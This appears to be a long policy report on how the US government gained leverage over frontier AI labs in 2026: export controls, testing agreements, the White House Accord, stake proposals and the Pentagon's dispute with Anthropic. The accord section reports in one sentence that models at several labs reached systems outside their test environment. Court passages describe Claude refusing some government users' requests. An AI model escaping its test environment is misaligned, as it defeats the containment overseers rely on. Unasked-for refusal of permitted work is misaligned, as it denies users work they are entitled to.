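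On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the export licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, it withdrew the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) describes this as the end of an 18-day standoff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

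The order's legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on a 2018 law covering emerging technologies, and on rules meant to keep American products from foreign military intelligence. Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. It also counted use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Commerce has since withdrawn it, so the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

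Whether or not the order was legal, it worked. On the evening of 12 June the government took over from Anthropic the decision about who could use its models. Anthropic could not refuse without defying a legal directive, and a product with hundreds of millions of users went offline. The government did this with a letter to one company, without owning shares in Anthropic or needing a new law. None of the contracts, clearances or board appointments had an effect on that scale.

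The government may have influenced a second lab without sending a letter. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that officials had asked for the limit. OpenAI described it as a short-term step towards a wider release. In principle the company could have refused, but it had just watched the government shut down a competitor's best models, which may have made the request harder to turn down.

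As of early December 2026, no published export rule specifically covers model weights or foreign nationals' access to American models. But it is still unsettled whether Commerce may impose such a control by letter, and labs have to plan for another such letter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. A lab with such checks could obey the next order without cutting off its American customers, which would also make that order much easier for the government to issue.

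## Has the government gained oversight or ownership of the labs?

### Testing agreements

In August 2024, the month Cheng and Katzke published their paper, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well.

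CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its testers see more than a customer would. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they evaluate models before and after public release, and developers often give them versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets the testers find out what a model can do, including things it would normally refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased.

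The announcement mentions no power to delay or block a release. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so on paper, officials get information about a model, but the company can still release it if the results are worrying.

President Trump added a second arrangement on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", partly on the basis of classified tests. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. Lawyers writing on Mondaq note that an earlier plan had a 90-day window. They think participation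 could become almost compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. This is weaker than a ban on licensing, because officials can still require a licence under any other law that gives them the power. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic's two best models.

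Outsiders can't easily check how the new arrangement works. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, the tests or the start date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). On 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret the next day, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

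In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and judges which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models and government agencies keep the final say. She also wants published criteria for trusted partners, because early access to a frontier model is valuable and a company that officials turn down currently has no standard to appeal to.

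### Did the government change a release?

The best test so far is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first model that the US government asked an American company to restrict before launch. Two White House offices made the request, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had capabilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos, and that they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

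OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that from 26 June, when the limited release began, customers needed government clearance to use the model. Officials decided case by case, and the criteria were unclear, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

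OpenAI said that this process ended with a green light from the government, but a White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belong entirely to the companies. Both accounts can be accurate, because no law required OpenAI to get permission, but it still waited until officials were satisfied.

For those 13 days, officials decided who could use the model. They had real control over the decision, but the delay was short and disrupted OpenAI fairly little. Sam Altman had told his staff to expect a delay of a couple of weeks. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. The shutdown of Anthropic's models can't fully explain why OpenAI agreed, because Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the shutdown.

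The government may also have changed the labs' products. Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" during its talks with the government (Smillie, 2026). He didn't say what they were, so they could have been anything from new safeguards to a different launch plan. The evidence is firmer for Anthropic, which added cybersecurity safeguards during the talks that led Commerce to lift its export restrictions. Anthropic had a strong reason to agree because its models were offline.

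The government has also tried to influence who else tests American models. In 2026 it asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. By 11 October it had reversed course, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The government needed no licence or contract to make the request, and a lab that complied would have lost a second assessment of its models before release.

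### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

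The text fits on one page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls and audits that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from getting into other computer systems in unintended ways.
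2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The concern about models entering other systems had a practical basis, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside the test environment.

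The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and has no stated penalty or enforcer. According to the accord, laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

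Under the accord, the auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's own board. A bad audit might embarrass the directors into action, but government officials would have no right to act on it and might never see it.

A White House task force now follows up on the accord. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) and later coverage. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is a vice chair. Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees AI as a security matter, but part of the task force's job is to prevent "overregulation" (*White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

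On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

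These dates make the accord easier to judge, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor, but they don't make it much stronger. The commitments remain voluntary, and no date applies to the audits, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could hire an auditor on time, and the first finding might still come a year later. The companies also write their own minimum standards, so a company could meet the deadline with a weak standard.

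For now, the government has persuaded six companies to supervise themselves more carefully. The accord could matter more if Congress or an agency later made its four layers compulsory, because the companies would already have the teams and auditors in place and would find it hard to argue that the rules were unworkable.

### Inspectors inside the labs

Cheng and Katzke imagined government inspectors working permanently inside the labs. Anthropic now has something similar, but with nongovernment inspectors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

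METR has access comparable to a bank examiner's, but it lacks an examiner's power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and although it can publish a damning report, Anthropic decides what to do about it.

This may still be good oversight. An evaluator who works among the staff can notice things that a visiting tester would miss, and a published report reaches customers and investors as well as officials. But the arrangement is as much evidence against Cheng and Katzke's prediction as for it, because a lab let inspectors in, as they expected, but the government did not do the inspecting.

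### Proposals for public ownership

The government has talked about owning part of the labs more than it has acted on the idea. In early June 2026, Trump said he would meet AI companies about a "partnership" to give Americans a share in them (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). He told reporters such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing". Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own a 50% stake in the large AI companies. The legal mechanism for either plan was unclear.

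OpenAI seems to have raised the idea first. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company approached the White House more than a year before Trump's remarks. On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had suggested giving the government a 5 percent stake, and that other AI developers might give up 5 percent too. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might need an act of Congress. A week later Altman said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

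By early December 2026 neither the government nor any frontier lab had announced an agreed stake.

A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would have been worth $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. In late September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would make the same stake worth $70 billion, or roughly $200 for every American. Sanders's 50 percent would be worth $700 billion at that valuation.

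OpenAI's reported offer of a 5 percent stake would mostly transfer money to the government and give it little control. With 5 percent of the votes, the government would lose any contested vote unless other shareholders agreed with it, so it could not by itself appoint a director, stop a training run or delay a release. Sanders's proposed 50 percent stake would shift decisions to the government because the other shareholders could no longer outvote it, provided that its shares carried ordinary voting rights.

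The government can own a large stake in a company and still have little power over it, as with Intel. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker, twice the share in OpenAI's reported offer. Intel said at the time that the government would have no board seat and would vote with the board on most matters. The government has more power over U.S. Steel, where it holds only a golden share but can veto plant closures. It obtained that share as a condition of approving the company's merger with Japan's Nippon Steel.

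The government could ask for special rights over OpenAI too, but it would need something to offer or withhold. With U.S. Steel, it could withhold approval of a merger. OpenAI can raise tens of billions of dollars from private investors, so federal money alone would probably not persuade it to accept a veto, but permission to release its models might. The events of June 2026 showed that officials could stop a lab from serving its customers, which is more relevant here than the size of any stake.

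### Should the government own shares in what it regulates?

Adam Thierer's essay for R Street is the fullest case against public stakes. He argues that the US leads in technology because companies can try things without asking permission, and that officials with a stake in the labs would start choosing which companies and technical approaches to support. Companies would then put their effort into pleasing politicians. The established labs might welcome this, since government protection would help them keep out new competitors. To share AI's wealth or reduce its dangers, he would prefer broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

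That might explain why a company would offer the government a 5 percent stake. A lab that gives away a small stake with few rights keeps its independence and gains a powerful ally. OpenAI has not said this was its motive, and a sincere wish to share the gains from AI would lead to the same offer.

Thierer also worries about free speech. AI models are becoming a common source of information, and a government with a stake in them could press for answers it liked. His main example is the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and jokes about Trump. But the chairman's power over those broadcasters came from licensing, not ownership. The example therefore supports a broader fear of government leverage over AI companies, which could also come from the "rules that apply to everyone" that Thierer prefers.

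Ownership adds a problem that regulation alone does not, because a government with shares in a lab would be regulating its own investment. Suppose CAISI tested a new OpenAI model, found that it could help people attack power grids, and advised a six-month delay. If OpenAI's value fell by 10 percent as a result, a $70 billion public stake would lose $7 billion. This would matter even if nobody gave a corrupt order, because officials and voters who had been promised a dividend could see how much caution had cost.

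Thierer finds a similar pattern in older industries. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance tends to equate the public interest with the interests of the companies it already relies on. Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and prices, and concluded that the airlines had captured it so thoroughly that the government should abolish it. The board did not own any airlines, and owning shares in them would have given it another reason to protect them.

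The conflict is easy to exaggerate. A loss of $7 billion is about a thousandth of what the federal government spends in a year, and the government already wants American AI companies to succeed, for the sake of taxes, jobs and the competition with China. Giving it an equal stake in every large lab would also remove the temptation to favour one of them, though it might still favour them all over a newcomer. Kalash's fund would have limited voting rights, but the government would keep the financial interest that could make a regulator too lenient.

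A small stake could weaken the government's oversight while giving it almost no control. This is a problem for any theory that treats shareholding as a step towards state power.

### Nationalizing labs that fail

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (not the senator) propose going much further by nationalizing the labs, but only if they fail as businesses. They argue that this could well happen. Frontier models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months. The best ones perform much alike, which pushes prices down, and developers in China and elsewhere give away models that are only a few months behind. The labs could therefore be very useful to the public and still be bad investments.

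In that case they would turn OpenAI and Anthropic into government agencies and split each into two parts. One part would do research and product development and work like the existing national laboratories, with Congress overseeing it. The other would run the data centres and work like a public water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules on fees. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs. A public lab could publish more of its work and refuse advertising. The country would also no longer pay for several companies to train similar models at the same time.

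This is total nationalization, but it avoids some of the obstacles that made Cheng and Katzke think a takeover was unlikely. They stressed the cost of buying such large companies, but a lab that investors had abandoned would be cheap. In their own precedents, the government stepped in at General Motors and created Conrail to rescue bankrupt businesses. Washington might end up owning a lab because it was weak, whereas Cheng and Katzke were mainly thinking about labs that had become dangerously powerful.

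The condition had not been met by the autumn of 2026. Schneier and Sanders published their essay on 23 August. Five weeks later, OpenAI was seeking funding at a $1.4 trillion valuation, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. High valuations can collapse, and Schneier and Sanders say they don't know when the bubble might burst.

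Staffing is a harder problem for their plan. They think much of the labs' value lies in their scientists and engineers, but they would bring pay into line with the civil service and let anyone who objected leave. If every private lab had failed, most researchers might have nowhere better to go. But if Google were still hiring, the government could end up owning two labs' brands and many chips, while many of the people who knew how to use the chips worked for a competitor.

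## Can the government force a lab that refuses?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its Claude models, and the Trump administration tried to cut the company off from the government and its contractors. The case is the best evidence of what officials can do to a frontier lab that refuses.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Until then the Pentagon had been a satisfied customer. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which it could select and attack targets without a human decision. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary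 Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the government.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the people who wrote surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the demand general policy by instructing officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

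The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who sets the limits on the military's use of Claude. Under the Pentagon's wording, only the law restricts the military, while Anthropic wanted to add two limits of its own. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions, but that officials would have to call the company in real time to get one. A military would understandably dislike that, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its contract terms and could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude.

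Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second implied that the military needed it.

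Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had been the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, but could not "in good conscience" accept the new terms.

The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems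 within 180 days.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Since Hegseth's instruction covered every AI contract, the companies that signed agreements in May, including Google and Microsoft, presumably accepted the "any lawful use" term too, and xAI probably did as well. But most of the wording is secret, and OpenAI says its agreement still contains three red lines, so the term may mean something slightly different in each contract.

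### What could the Defense Production Act compel?

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Officials clearly could have used the act's priority power to require Anthropic to serve the Pentagon first if the company had too little computing power for everyone. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* traces the act's use from steel and ships in the Korean War to medical supplies during Covid. In most of these cases, the government wanted more of a product or wanted it sooner.

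Anthropic was already willing to sell Claude to the Pentagon, but Hegseth wanted different terms. The act is much less clear about whether the government can force a company to change its terms. The regulations on priority orders generally let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that the two exclusions were regular terms, since its agreements for Pentagon use had always included them. This defence might have failed, because Commerce can direct a company to accept an order anyway.

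Compelling Anthropic to train a different model would be harder still. jhallard, a blogger who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, notes that it is unclear whether the act can compel a company to make a new product, even one as simple as a mask. The government can specify the mask it wants, but nobody can specify in advance exactly how a model will behave after training. Forcing a change to what a model will say could also raise constitutional questions about free speech.

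jhallard is not a lawyer and expects a determined government to change the law if it has to. That would probably require Congress. According to Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, the sections of the act that once allowed the government to seize property have expired, and the president cannot take private property without Congress's consent.

### What did the designation bar?

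Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so two courts heard the case. Both laws concern the risk that someone will tamper with a product to spy on or disrupt government systems, but they differ in whose tampering they cover.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law of 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
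| What the Pentagon can bar | The supplier's products in national security systems, whether sold directly or through a contractor | Contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Judge Lin struck the designation down on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld it, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

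A valid designation under either law does not restrict most of a lab's business. Anthropic can still sell Claude to the public and to ordinary companies. A defence contractor can still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, such as answering questions from its airline customers. Neither law lets the defence secretary forbid all trade with a supplier, which Hegseth's announcement tried to do. Trump's order to civilian agencies also went beyond what the laws allow.

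### Two courts, two answers

Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She relied heavily on the government's own words. Hegseth had called Anthropic's conduct "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written in his four-page memo justifying the designation that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

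The government argued that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin rejected this because the Pentagon had accepted the two exclusions for two years, and nothing in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael's friendly email of 4 March also weakened the government's case. So did its April talks with Anthropic about using the company's new model, Mythos, because officials do not usually seek software from a company they believe will sabotage it.

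She also found little evidence for the danger Michael had warned of in his memo, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot access, alter or shut down the Pentagon's copy, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin ruled that Hegseth had broken the 2010 law and had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond before he acted. She blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors as well, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

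A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, said that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

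Lin had looked at similar incidents and thought them weak evidence. In one, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Another appears to be the dispute Katsas mentioned. An Anthropic executive had questioned a military use in a conversation with a software supplier, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

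The majority also saw no retaliation, because it thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's opinions about AI. In urgent cases, the law lets an agency act before hearing from the supplier, and the judges thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair hearing. They left it to the president and the defence secretary to choose between competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

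Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). Her two colleagues were more worried about the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box".

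That worry applies to every frontier model, including those the Pentagon has put on its classified networks. Anthropic differed mainly in refusing the contract term. If refusing a term is enough to support a finding of risk, the Pentagon has a penalty it can threaten in any negotiation over AI. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

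The case for the government is that a supplier should not have a say in how the country fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to call the company a security risk, since openly stating terms is quite different from sabotage.

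On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

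The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's judgment blocks the wider bans.

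### Punishing a lab and commanding it

The Pentagon could have ended the dispute by changing suppliers. When Lin first paused the bans in March, she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The designation also made contractors stop using Claude in their Pentagon work. But neither ruling requires Anthropic to change Claude or its terms, and the government has not forced the company to provide a model for autonomous weapons.

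So Anthropic still controls the decision that started the dispute. The Pentagon got AI from more willing companies, which may be all it needed. Its position would be weaker if one lab had a far better model than the rest, because switching suppliers would then mean accepting worse AI.

The commercial cost to Anthropic is hard to measure, but losing the Pentagon contract was a small part of it. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin's court that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It put the total loss at "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026.

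That was a forecast by a company trying to win a lawsuit, and it assumed the bans Lin later blocked would remain in force. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's later claim that the designation had already cost it billions. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one private company.

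Anthropic can lose more business than the law requires, because contractors may not want to work out which uses of Claude are safe. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

Anthropic survived all this and was still preparing to sell shares to the public. Its relations with Washington did not collapse either. By April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, and four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic signed the White House Accord. A smaller lab that depended on defence contractors might have had to give in.

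### Could a lab leave the country?

A lab that expected more of this treatment might want to move abroad. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that the president could easily stop such a move without asking Congress.

The government would start with the lab's advanced chips. Moving them out of the United States counts as an export even if the owner stays the same, so officials could refuse a licence. The president could then try to stop the lab from transferring its money or model weights by using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows him to freeze assets and block transactions involving foreign countries or citizens when he declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Violating the export rules or an order under the Act is a crime.

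Moving a frontier lab abroad in secret would be almost impossible. Smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, while a lab would need to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of staff. A lab could abandon its American chips and start again abroad, but the US government could press chipmakers not to supply it by threatening to cut off their access to American equipment and software. International banks would also have to choose between doing business with the lab and doing business in the US.

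The government has allowed many chip exports, so it might be less strict than Redwood expects. Redwood answers that chip sales bring money to American companies, while a lab's departure would mostly bring losses. It would also humiliate the government. A lab could try to move gradually by building more data centres overseas, but Washington would still have leverage over it as long as it used American cloud companies or banks.

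This weakens the labs' bargaining position at home, because a threat to leave means little if everyone knows the government can block it. Redwood also thinks it would be much easier to keep a lab in the country than to nationalize it. The government can stop chips from leaving by refusing permission, but it cannot make a lab produce good models that way.

### What if the staff quit?

jhallard argues that the people who build frontier models are the main limit on government coercion. Officials could seize a lab's chips, data and model weights, but much of what makes the lab successful is knowledge that its researchers have never written down. They know which experiments are worth trying and why a training run is going wrong. A seized model would still work, but within a year it could be well behind the competition.

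In jhallard's imagined example, the government forces Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refuses certain military tasks. The lab obeys, but the work takes twice as long as usual because employees stop staying late and start doing extra paperwork to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave. Investors worry about political risk, and the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has already ordered. The government then bails it out in return for board seats, and ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

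The example is invented, but parts of it are plausible. California law lets researchers move freely between competitors, and many of the most important are rich enough to quit. They are hard to replace with money alone. jhallard points out that Meta offered researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars and, by early 2026, still had not caught up with the leading labs. Staff also seem to care about this kind of dispute. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, even though their employers were selling AI to the Pentagon.

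Researchers' threat to quit is strongest when another lab is hiring and isn't under the same government rules. The threat also matters only if officials want better models. If they want to stop a release or shut down a dangerous system, they may not mind if the researchers leave. The Commerce Department did not need enthusiastic staff when it cut off access to Anthropic's best models in June.

Redwood doubts that researchers who moved abroad could compete with American labs using only what they remember, while jhallard thinks this knowledge is the part of a lab that a government most needs and cannot seize. Both could be right. The researchers would still need chips, and a government that had the chips would need people who know how to use them, so neither could easily run a frontier lab alone.

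But jhallard expects the staff's bargaining power to shrink as labs automate their own research, and by December 2026 AI was writing most of the leading labs' code. A lab that depends on 15 executives supervising automated research would be easier to coerce than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. Officials could use board seats, regulation and the threat of personal liability, much as they can with a defence contractor. The government might therefore get more control by waiting a few years than by seizing a lab now.
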